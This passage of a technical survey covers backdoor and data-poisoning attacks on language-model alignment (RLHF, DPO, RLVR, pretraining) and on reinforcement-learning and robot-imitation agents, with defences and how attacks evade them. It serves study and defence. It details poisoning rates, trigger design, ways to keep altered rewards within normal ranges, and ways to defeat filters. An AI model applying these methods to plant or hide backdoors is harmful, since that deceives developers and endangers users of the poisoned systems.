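A game-playing agent usually gets its reward from a formula that its owner wrote. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers of language models collect people's judgements and derive a reward from them. Anyone who supplies judgements can therefore influence the reward.

### Where the reward comes from

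A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It then learns from example conversations, and reinforcement learning usually comes last. In reinforcement learning, the prompt is the state, and theorists often treat the whole response as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit.

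In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response y a score r(y) that fits these choices according to

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If one response scores 1 point higher than the other, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers it. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the version it started from, called the reference policy.

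Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. In the formula above, it scores a response y as β · log(π(y)/μ(y)), where π(y) is the response's probability under the model in training, μ(y) is its probability under the reference policy, and β is a constant.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems that have definite answers. A program provides the reward by comparing a maths answer with the correct one or running code against tests. A common version samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

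An outsider can influence RLHF as a paid annotator, who may write prompts as well as choose between responses, or as a user whose ratings the developer collects. In DPO, the outsider can tamper with a stored set of comparisons. In training on checked answers, the outsider can contribute prompts to the training set. All three methods also start from a pretrained model, which may have learned from web pages that anyone can publish.

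### Corrupting the reward model and the language model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest annotator who writes prompts that ask for harmful content, adds a secret word, and marks the more harmful response as better. The annotator wants a model that behaves safely until someone adds the word to a request.

They simulated this attack on a public set of about 42,500 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. An unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer response the higher score in 73% of test pairs. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, this fell to 42.5% when the secret word was present but stayed at about 74% when it was absent, so testing the reward model on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the attack.

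Planting the backdoor in the language model itself took about ten times as much poisoned data. The attacker had to poison around 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, before the backdoor appeared in the trained model. The larger model was no harder to backdoor.

The difference arises because the attacker has no direct control over the reinforcement learning stage. The attacker labels responses in the stored comparisons, but during training the language model writes its own responses, which the reward model scores. The language model must produce a harmful response to a prompt with the secret word before the reward model can reward it. More poisoned prompts give it more chances to do so and also strengthen the false reward. The reward model scored the harmful response higher in 57.5% of pairs with the secret word at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and in 72% at a rate of 5%. Rando and Tramèr suggest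 another reason, that RLHF already copes with noisy labels because honest annotators often disagree.

Running the reinforcement learning stage twice over the data lowered the necessary share to 3%, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than at 5%. Poisoning only prompts about a single topic also lowered it to 3%, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics. Reinforcement learning made the backdoor more general. When Rando and Tramèr trained a model on the same poisoned data by imitation alone, the secret word did not work on new prompts.

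The attack works only if the developer uses the same prompts in both stages and nobody checks the labels. If the prompts differed, the secret word would never appear during reinforcement learning. Searching the data for harmful prompts wouldn't expose the attacker, because developers deliberately include such prompts to teach the model to refuse. The attack would be harder if one person wrote the prompt and another compared the responses.

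Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, applied the same attack to DPO and three related methods and questioned their robustness too. A fixed secret word limits the attacker, since ordinary users are unlikely to type it. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, therefore used DPO to plant a backdoor that responds to a class of natural messages, in their case angry requests with violent intent. The backdoor worked on angry phrases absent from the poisoned data, and worked better on them than attacks with fixed triggers did.

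### How many comparisons an attacker must add

An attacker may instead want to change the model's behaviour on every prompt. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many comparisons an attacker must add to make the learner adopt a target policy. This extends policy teaching, described earlier for explicit rewards, to learners trained only on preferences. They assume the attacker knows the environment and the training method, and can construct a pair of responses with any desired difference in features.

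Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the attacker wants the reward model to learn weights ω† that make the target policy best. Each comparison in the data pulls the learned weights towards agreement with its label. If the two responses in an added comparison differ in reward by m under the weights ω†, the strength of its pull is

m/(1 + e^m).

The pull is weak when m is small, because the responses hardly differ, and when m is large, because weights near ω† already give the label a high probability. It peaks at about 0.28, when m = 1.28. The attacker therefore needs as many comparisons as the total pull of the existing data away from ω†, divided by 0.28.

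For single responses, this gives an upper limit of

(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖)/0.28,

where n is the number of existing comparisons and λ is the strength of a standard penalty on large weights. With λ = 1 and weights of length 1, the attacker needs only four comparisons if there are no others. With 10,000 existing comparisons, the limit is about 72,000. This second figure assumes that every existing comparison opposes the target as strongly as possible. If the honest data already favour the target policy, the attacker needs none.

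As with the pixel patch in Atari games, a backdoor needs far less poison, probably because honest data never contain the trigger.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues proved a lower limit. Leaving out rounding, the attacker must add at least

λ(D − √ε′)²/0.28 − n

comparisons, where D is the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the reference policy, and ε′ is the attacker's tolerance for error. DPO's training objective here includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is why distant targets need more poison. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to two-stage RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy.

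The comparison holds only for targets far from the reference policy. Because the formula subtracts n, it gives no useful limit for a large dataset unless D is also large. With 10,000 existing comparisons, λ = 1 and a tiny tolerance, D must exceed about 53 for the limit to rise above zero, and must be larger still for the theorem to show that DPO needs more poison than RLHF. Nika and colleagues argue that attackers usually want behaviour very different from the reference policy's. Their results for DPO cover log-linear policies, in which fixed features determine the probability of each response, so they don't carry over directly to a full language model.

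### Flipping existing labels

Reversing some labels in a stored dataset may be easier than inserting new comparisons. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analysed this attack on log-linear DPO. The attacker can't create new pairs of responses, so the existing data limit what the attack can achieve.

The analysis relies on the fact that, under the preference formula, each label the attacker flips shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the model has learned so far. This vector is β times the difference between the two responses' features. Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a 70% chance. The original label pulls the parameters towards that choice with strength 0.3, the remaining error, while the flipped label pulls them the other way with strength 0.7. The total change is 1, and it would be the same for any other starting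 probability.

The attacker can calculate how strongly the clean data pull the model away from the target policy, then look for a set of flips whose vectors add up to exactly the opposite of that pull. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so each flip contributes at most 2β. If β is 0.1 and the pull has length 10, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. Finding the smallest set that works is NP-hard in general.

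Yang and colleagues offer two search methods. BAL-A treats the problem as finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, and becomes slow as the dataset grows. BMP-A repeatedly picks the comparison whose vector best aligns with the remaining pull and subtracts that vector, stopping when the remainder is small or the budget runs out.

The same geometry gives the defender a certificate. No set of K flips can succeed if the required pull, less the attacker's tolerance, is longer than

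B · √(K + μK(K − 1)),

where B is the length of the longest vector and μ measures how closely any two vectors line up. With B = 1 and ten flips, this limit is 10 if all the vectors point the same way and 5.3 if μ is 0.2. A varied set of comparisons is thus harder to attack than a repetitive one. If a dataset fails the test, an attack may still be impossible.

The experiments used small samples from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test, the experimenters chose seven of 50 comparisons (14%) to flip, calculated a target policy from those flips, and ran both methods to recover them. Both found exactly those seven, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in about 0.0001 seconds. After retraining on the flipped data, the policy was 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. The tests show that the search works, but not how often an attacker could reach a target chosen for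 other reasons, because the experimenters built each target from a known set of flips. In a deep network, the effect of a flip generally depends on the current parameters, so the attacker can no longer treat it as a fixed vector.

### Learning from partly false comparisons

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, designed a learner for data in which an attacker has altered a share ε of the comparisons by changing the label, the recorded behaviour or both. Each comparison is between two H-step episodes in a linear MDP with d features.

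The learner first estimates the reward by trimming. If ε is 1% and there are 10,000 comparisons, it fits a reward function to the data, finds the 100 comparisons that this function explains worst, and fits again without them. It repeats this until the fit stops improving. When the recorded behaviour may also be false, the learner first filters out comparisons with unusual features. After estimating the reward, the learner passes it to an offline method that tolerates corruption, like those described earlier. If the data cover the environment unevenly, the learner keeps a set of plausible reward functions and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across that set.

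The guarantee depends on how well the data provide coverage. The table gives the order of the loss compared with a good policy, along with an example value. In the first row, ξ measures how well the data cover the least represented direction in feature space. The example uses single-step episodes with ten features, and sets ξ to 0.1 and all other constants to 1.

| Condition on the data | Order of the loss | Example, ε = 1% | Example, ε = 0.01% |
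|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction covered | (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ · ε · e^√log(1/ε) | 3.6 | 0.09 |
| Low relative condition number | H²d√ε + H^(5/4) · d^(3/4) · ε^(1/4) | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | H²d^(3/2)√ε | 3.2 | 0.32 |

In this example, a reward can't exceed about 3.2 in magnitude, so none of the bounds is very useful when 1% of the comparisons are corrupted. They become useful when one in 10,000 is corrupted. The algorithm also requires ε as an input. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the same problem with several agents.

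Trimming removes comparisons that don't fit the estimated reward function. It might not stop an attack like Rando and Tramèr's, in which the poisoned comparisons all follow one consistent rule. A large network can learn that rule, so after training the poisoned comparisons would probably fit the reward function as well as the clean ones.

### Poisoned prompts with an honest checker

Automatic checks remove the annotator, and an attacker can't make a correct checker accept a wrong answer. But checking only whether an answer is right doesn't show whether the response is safe. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) exploited this gap by adding 200 poisoned prompts to training sets for maths, science and programming, without changing the checker. The trained models behaved much as usual until a trigger appeared, and then complied with many requests they would otherwise have refused.

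The training sets contained between 8,000 and 13,000 examples, so 200 prompts made up just under 2% on average. The share was higher in maths and lower in science. The table shows the results for maths. The attack success rate is the share of triggered harmful requests that produced a harmful response.

| Model | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Task accuracy, clean training | Task accuracy, poisoned training |
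|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

Across all three subjects, poisoning raised the success rate by an average of about 54 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives the average loss of safety as 73%, which doesn't match these results.) Without the trigger, the models' safety scores were within about one point of those after clean training. Task accuracy hardly changed either, so a developer who monitored only these figures would have no reason to suspect the data.

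Guo and colleagues' attack needed about a tenth as many poisoned examples as Rando and Tramèr's. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and measures of harm, but it suggests that replacing human judges with an accurate program doesn't by itself make training safer from poisoning.

Clean reinforcement learning may also fail to remove a backdoor from an earlier stage. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token set of web text and trained models on it from scratch. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

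A trigger counted as working on a prompt if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the more effective of two triggers worked on 92.0% of prompts after training on example conversations, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning with checked answers. The clean stages probably had so little effect because the trigger never appeared in them. The other trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts at the end of training.

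In these experiments, the final success rate of the more effective trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Rando and Tramèr had found no such trend, but they compared only two sizes and poisoned a different stage of training.

### Demonstrations and real incidents

In all these experiments, researchers poisoned models they had trained themselves. Companies have published similar demonstrations. In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, ServiceNow researchers planted hidden triggers in AI agents through their training process and concluded that adversaries could easily do the same.

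Attackers have reached the software that AI developers use. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported in November that two releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building agents contained malicious code that stole login credentials for cloud and software development services. An attacker might use such credentials to alter training data, but the malicious code itself did not poison a model.

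None of these works documents a real case of someone sabotaging a language model's reinforcement learning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoors are hard to detect, and Banerjee's essay on protecting AI systems from tampering adds that poisoned training examples may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. Such sabotage could therefore easily go unnoticed, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

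## Backdoors with bounded rewards and untrusted simulators (from 2024)

The first backdoors in game-playing agents used fixed false rewards, such as TrojDRL's +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. These rewards worked in Atari games, but they fail where a single action has large later consequences. If an attacker makes them larger to compensate, they become easy to spot. A group at Northeastern University has since built three attacks that overcome these limits.

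### Why a fixed reward is not enough

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) illustrates the problem with an environment in which the agent's first move is either to continue, which earns 1 on every later step, or to quit, which ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. Suppose an attacker wants the agent to quit whenever a trigger appears, and sets the reward to +c for quitting and −c for continuing. Quitting is then worth c and continuing is worth 99 − c, so the attack works only if c is above 49.5. With a discount factor of 0.995, c has to be above 99.5, although the true rewards never exceed 1.

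A large c can also spoil the agent's normal behaviour. *SleeperNets* gives the example of an environment with a fast path and a slow path to the finish. Triggers appear at random during training, so an agent on the slow path meets more of them and collects +c more often. With settings from the paper's own tests, c = 40 and a trigger on 0.5% of steps, each extra step brings an average bonus of 0.2. If each step of delay reduces the agent's return by less than that, the agent learns to take the slow path, and its owner sees it perform poorly even when no trigger is present. The paper proves that fixed rewards can't guarantee both a working trigger and normal behaviour, however large c or the poisoning rate is.

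### Waiting until the episode ends

TrojDRL's attacker has to choose each false reward during play. In the SleeperNets attack, the attacker waits until the episode is over, picks some of its steps at random, and edits them before the agent learns from them. By then the attacker can see what the agent earned after each step. If the agent took action a in a state with the trigger and then reached state s′, the ideal false reward is

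1[a is the target action] − γ · V(s′).

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. Subtracting this value cancels the effect of later rewards, so a triggered state is worth 1 if the agent takes the target action and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the state after continuing is worth 100. Continuing when the trigger is present therefore brings a reward of −99 and a total of 0, while quitting brings a total of 1.

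The attacker also corrects the reward for the previous step. The starting state is worth 99 without the trigger but only 1 with it, so an agent might learn to avoid whatever leads there. Adding 0.99 × (99 − 1), or about 97, to the previous reward removes this effect.

With both changes, a policy is optimal in the altered environment if and only if it takes the target action in every triggered state and is optimal for the original task everywhere else. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the exact values. In practice, the attacker has to estimate these values from the episode, and a deep network may not find the optimal policy, so the experiments are a better guide than the proof to how well the attack works.

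The experiments used PPO agents on six tasks, with three training runs each. The normal score is the agent's score without the trigger, as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's.

| Task | Attack success, SleeperNets | Attack success, TrojDRL | Attack success, BadRL | Normal score, SleeperNets | Normal score, TrojDRL | Normal score, BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
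| Safety Car (navigation) | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Trade BTC (trading) | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 26.6% | 98.1% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These were weakened versions of the older attacks. Neither could change the agent's actions, and BadRL used a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one. But SleeperNets did not need either capability. Its attacker stopped adding poison whenever the success rate reached 100%, which lowered the poisoning rate in Breakout to 0.001%.

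Seeing the whole episode helps the attacker even without larger reward changes. In one test on Highway Merge, the attacker left out the V(s′) term so that all three attacks changed rewards by the same amount. SleeperNets still succeeded more than 95% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.25%. TrojDRL needed ten times that rate to pass 90%, and the agent's normal score then fell by 11%.

### Staying within the normal range

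A reward of −99 is conspicuous if genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. Rathbun and colleagues found that in Q*bert, where rewards have that range, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple check for values outside the range would catch them with no false alarms. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can disable the attack even if no one notices it. In the example, an attacker limited to rewards between 0 and 1 can make quitting worth at most 1, while continuing is still worth 99.

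The "inception" attack solves this by changing the record of what the agent did. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps where the agent chose well, inserts the trigger into the stored observation, replaces the stored action with the target action, and sets the reward to the highest value seen so far. In the example, the agent continued and later earned 99. In the edited record, it saw the trigger, quit, received 1 and then earned 99, for a total of 100. Quitting therefore looks better than continuing, which is worth only 99, and every reward is within the normal range.

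The stronger version of TrojDRL also manipulates actions, but it makes the agent carry out the target action. The agent experiences the true consequences, so it tries the action more often without coming to value it more. In the inception attack, the agent credits the target action with the consequences of a good action. The attacker also inserts the trigger at some steps where the agent chose badly, leaves the action unchanged and sets the reward to the minimum, which makes the other actions look worse.

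Rathbun and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this attack makes the target action optimal in every triggered state and leaves the best normal policy unchanged. The ideal attacker knows the best action in each state, while their practical attack, Q-Incept, estimates it with a separate Q-network trained on the agent's true experience. They compared Q-Incept with the older attacks on seven tasks and restricted all three to the range of rewards seen so far.

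| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Q-Incept succeeded every time in five of the seven tasks. It depends on the swapped action, and without that step its success rate on CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. Breakout is a poor test of an attack because the player can often stand still for several frames without consequence, and even the oldest method succeeds there.

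Highway Merge was the hardest task, probably because all its rewards are positive, so the attacker can't penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger. Crashing also ends the episode at once, so the agent loses a lot of reward by taking the target action (merging right, into other cars). Designers might therefore make a task harder to poison by how they choose its rewards, much as a lowest possible reward protects some of the environments in the section on cheap attacks.

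### Changing rewards and nothing else

The inception attacker has to edit observations, actions and rewards together. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, planted backdoors by changing only the stored rewards. They didn't need to insert a trigger into the training data because they chose one that a normal agent rarely encounters. The trigger is a head angle between 3° and 4° for Hopper, and a head leaning back more than 34° for Walker2D.

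The attacker first trains a normal policy, then defines a target policy that matches it except in triggered states, where the target policy takes an action that makes the robot fall. One network learns Q-values under which the target policy is best by a margin ε, and another learns the smallest reward changes that would produce those Q-values. This method adapts Ma and colleagues' attack on stored batches to an attacker who doesn't know the environment and learns from the victim's data as it arrives.

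With ε = 0.5, Hopper's score dropped by 2.2% without the trigger and by 82.3% with it. With ε = 0.25, Walker2D's score dropped by 4.6% without the trigger and by 71.3% with it. These settings are favourable to the attacker, who has to find a suitable margin for each robot, because at ε = 0.5 Walker2D's score dropped by 25.6% even without the trigger. Making a robot fall is also easy, and Zhang and colleagues leave more structured goals, such as redirecting the robot to another task, to future work.

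Zhang and colleagues' method changes rewards less than simpler attacks do, by spreading small changes over many states. In CartPole, the average squared change in triggered states was 1.64, compared with 4.0 to 10.0 for three simpler attacks. Across all states, it was 1.58, only slightly below the 1.75 of the best simpler attack. The method does not restrict the altered rewards to the normal range, so a range check might still catch some of them.

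### A simulator that ignores the agent's actions

All these attackers need access to the memory that stores the victim's training data. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* studies a developer who releases a simulator that plants backdoors. Robotics simulators such as MuJoCo receive an action and return the next state, and the user's code calculates the reward. The developer can therefore change what the agent observes and how the simulator carries out its actions, but can't see or change the rewards and doesn't know the user's task.

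The attack, Daze, relies on the fact that random actions are bad for almost any task. It works as follows:

1. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the state it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again. Obeying the trigger costs nothing.
3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and carries out random actions instead. It also adds a visible disturbance to the observations, so the agent can tell these steps from normal ones.
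4. The user's code calculates honest rewards for the resulting bad behaviour, and the agent learns to avoid it by taking the target action.

For robots with continuous actions, the number of random steps grows with the distance between the agent's action and the target. In the main tests, a miss of 0.5 led to four random steps and a miss of 1 to eight. This gives the agent a reason to move closer to the target action even if it still misses.

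The theory assumes that no optimal policy ever chooses actions at random. If so, any optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state and is also optimal for the original task. The assumption can fail in some states, for example where two paths are equally long, but the attack should still work as long as the agent later reaches a state where random actions hurt its performance.

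At a poisoning rate of 1%, Daze succeeded 92.4% of the time on HalfCheetah, 94.1% on Hopper and 98.5% on the robot arm Reacher, all MuJoCo tasks. Success meant that every component of the action was within 0.2 of the target. On four Atari games, it succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time, close to the rates of attacks that can rewrite rewards. In the MuJoCo tests, the trigger was an extra number added to the agent's observations, so the results show that the learning mechanism works but give little evidence about whether a camera would pick up a real trigger.

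### Triggers in front of real robots

The same paper reports tests of camera-based triggers on two robots trained in simulation. A wheeled Turtlebot2 had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and a Fetch robot had to carry a ball to a table. With the trigger in view, the Turtlebot2 drove straight ahead and crashed, while the Fetch robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The success rates for these tasks, 92.3% and 93.2%, come from simulation. The hardware tests were demonstrations, with speed recordings from one Turtlebot2 run with the trigger and one without.

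Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured success on a physical robot. Their TurtleBot3 navigates with a camera and LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor but can't control the LiDAR readings, which differ every time the robot passes. A policy that learned to respond to a fixed patch with one set of readings may not respond when the readings change.

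Huang and colleagues therefore trained an image generator to produce many variants of the patch, and varied their size, brightness and visibility. They inserted the patches at the 5% of training steps with the largest "advantage", meaning the outcome differed most from what the agent expected. They wanted the trained robot to turn left, turn right, drive straight or stop when it saw a patch.

| Attack on a PPO agent | Reached the goal, no patch | Obeyed the patch |
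|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets came last here, although it succeeded every time in the six simulated tasks in its own paper, where its rewards were unrestricted. The success rate of Huang and colleagues' attack fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch instead of the generated ones, so variety in the trigger accounts for much of the improvement. Tripling the poisoning rate to 15% raised the success rate only to 89.4%, and the robot then reached its goal in 81.6% of normal trials.

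The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older attacks. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add patches to a small part of the training data, but their algorithm also trains the policy directly to produce the target movement at those steps. This direct training requires control of the training code, and it may account for some of the lead over attacks that work through rewards.

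### Defences and what they assume

Someone who downloads a trained policy usually can't find out how it was trained, so most defences work on the finished policy or its inputs. The defence in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) filters each observation before it reaches the policy. The defender collects observations from an environment known to be free of triggers and finds the directions in which they normally vary, called the safe subspace. The filter projects each new observation onto this subspace, which removes any part of the observation that lies outside it. For instance, if the corner of the screen is always black in normal play, the filter removes a white patch there.

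The method needs no retraining and comes with a proof, but the proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the method to agents that manage mobile networks, makes the same assumption, and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean observations.

An attacker can choose a trigger that breaks the assumption. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used a missing tile in Breakout's wall. Tiles often disappear in normal play, so the filter leaves the gap in place, and the agent's score under attack did not recover. Rathbun and colleagues got around the filter another way. The filter leaves a large remnant of an ordinary patch in the image, so their attacker ran the same filter during training and taught the agent to respond to the remnant. The filter had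 cut Q-Incept's success rate to 18% with an ordinary trigger, but with the adapted one, every filter setting either let the attack through or ruined the agent's normal play.

Other defences try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy to ignore it. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this without knowledge of the attack, but needs a clean environment. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports better results than earlier defences. According to Yu and colleagues, both methods look for abnormal rewards, which a bounded-reward attack is designed to avoid. They tested both alongside BehaviorGuard, which monitors the agent's actions. The table gives the share of lost performance that each defence restored, where 1 is a full recovery.

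| Defence | Standard attacks | Bounded-reward attack | Trigger spread over four frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| SHINE | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| BehaviorGuard | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.98 |

Bounded rewards weaken BIRD and SHINE but don't defeat them. Rathbun and colleagues had concluded that no existing defence was immediately applicable to inception attacks, though they tested only projection. BehaviorGuard's lead may depend on the games, because when it overrides an action, it substitutes the most common action at that time step in clean play without checking that the situation is the same. This is better suited to games that unfold in much the same way each time than to a robot in a changing room.

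Vyas and colleagues' own defence monitors the policy network's activations, which are the outputs of its neurons. They trained simple classifiers on 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and flagged unusual patterns. In a maze where the trigger was a cross of lava squares, the classifiers detected up to 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. If ten episodes in 10,000 contained the trigger, there would be about nine correct alarms and 300 false ones. The method requires access to the network's weights and a safe fallback for each alarm, such as a human operator. An attacker who controls training could probably also teach the network to keep its activations close to normal, which these tests don't cover.

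Each of these defences needs clean observations or clean episodes, and a user of a malicious simulator may have none. Daze's disturbances also resemble domain randomisation, a standard technique that varies a simulator at random so that robots cope better with the real world. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* recommends simulators whose code the user can inspect. A user who owns the physical robot could also collect clean observations from it, at greater expense. Securing training would still not rule out a backdoor. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) inserted one into a finished policy without any training data, and it evaded two leading defences.

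## Poisoned demonstrations in imitation learning and robotics (mainly from 2025)

Many robots learn by imitating demonstrations, without rewards. An attacker who alters the demonstrations can change what such a robot learns, because its policy copies them.

### Copying and its errors

Behaviour cloning, the usual method of imitation learning, is a form of supervised learning. Each record pairs a state with the demonstrator's action, and training makes that action more likely in that state.

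A small mistake can take the robot to a state that no demonstrator visited, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to go wrong again. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. On average it loses about 5 steps of a 100-step task, but about 19 of a 200-step task. The loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length. According to *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), no method can improve on this growth rate in the worst case unless it can interact with the environment or knows its transitions.

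In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor without changing any recorded actions, so checking the demonstrator's actions would not reveal it. In a car-racing game, they added a 3 × 3-pixel red patch to 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator pressed the accelerator, or 2.3% of all the data. The trained policy accelerated on 96% of frames with the patch, compared with 31% without poisoning, and its normal score hardly changed.

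The damage depended on timing. With 100 triggers at random moments, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. It fell to −4,732 when the attacker waited until the policy was almost certain of an action other than accelerating, such as turning at a sharp bend. Only one action is likely to be right at such moments, so a wrong one takes the car into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. This attacker has to see the policy's action probabilities and add pixels to the camera image while the car is driving.

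### Learning from partly false demonstrations

Defences against false demonstrations predate this attack. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) assigns a weight to each demonstration during training so that the policy can ignore adversarial ones. *Divide and Repair* (2023) compares demonstrations with a small trusted set and keeps only the acceptable parts, which improved an agent's rewards in LunarLander.

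Liu and colleagues' Robust Behavior Cloning comes with a proof. It assumes that an attacker has replaced a share ε of the state-action records with anything at all. The learner splits the data at random into batches of at most 1/(3ε) records, or three records if ε is 10%. At most a third of the batches can then contain a false record. The learner looks for a policy π that no rival π′ can beat on the median batch:

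minimise over π, maximise over π′: median of [ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)]

Here ℓⱼ measures how badly a policy predicts the actions in batch j. Because most batches are clean, false records can't push the median beyond the range of the clean values.

With N records and |Π| candidate policies, and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, the policy's shortfall from the expert is of order

(1/(1 − γ)²) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ),

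where τ is the value that the learner reaches in the problem above. It includes a term of order ε, so more data can't reduce the shortfall to zero. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, that term alone gives 1,000, ignoring constants, although the highest possible total reward is 100 if each reward is at most 1. The experiments are more encouraging. On four simulated robots with up to 20% of the actions replaced, the method did nearly as well as behaviour cloning on clean data.

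This guarantee does not rule out a backdoor, because it averages over the states the expert visits, and a trigger the expert never saw does not affect that average.

### From failure to chosen movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. For a typical arm, each step consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Developers usually take a public model, such as OpenVLA or π0.5, and fine-tune it on demonstrations of their own tasks. An attacker could tamper with the demonstrations, the public model or, if training is outsourced, the training service. Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks.

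In *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker runs the training. The attacker first changes the part of the model that processes images, so that a trigger produces very unusual internal signals while clean images produce the same signals as before. The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest on clean demonstrations. The rest never learns to respond to the trigger's signals, so the robot moves erratically when the trigger appears. In LIBERO, the poisoned OpenVLA models completed 93–100% of tasks without the trigger and 0–5% with it.

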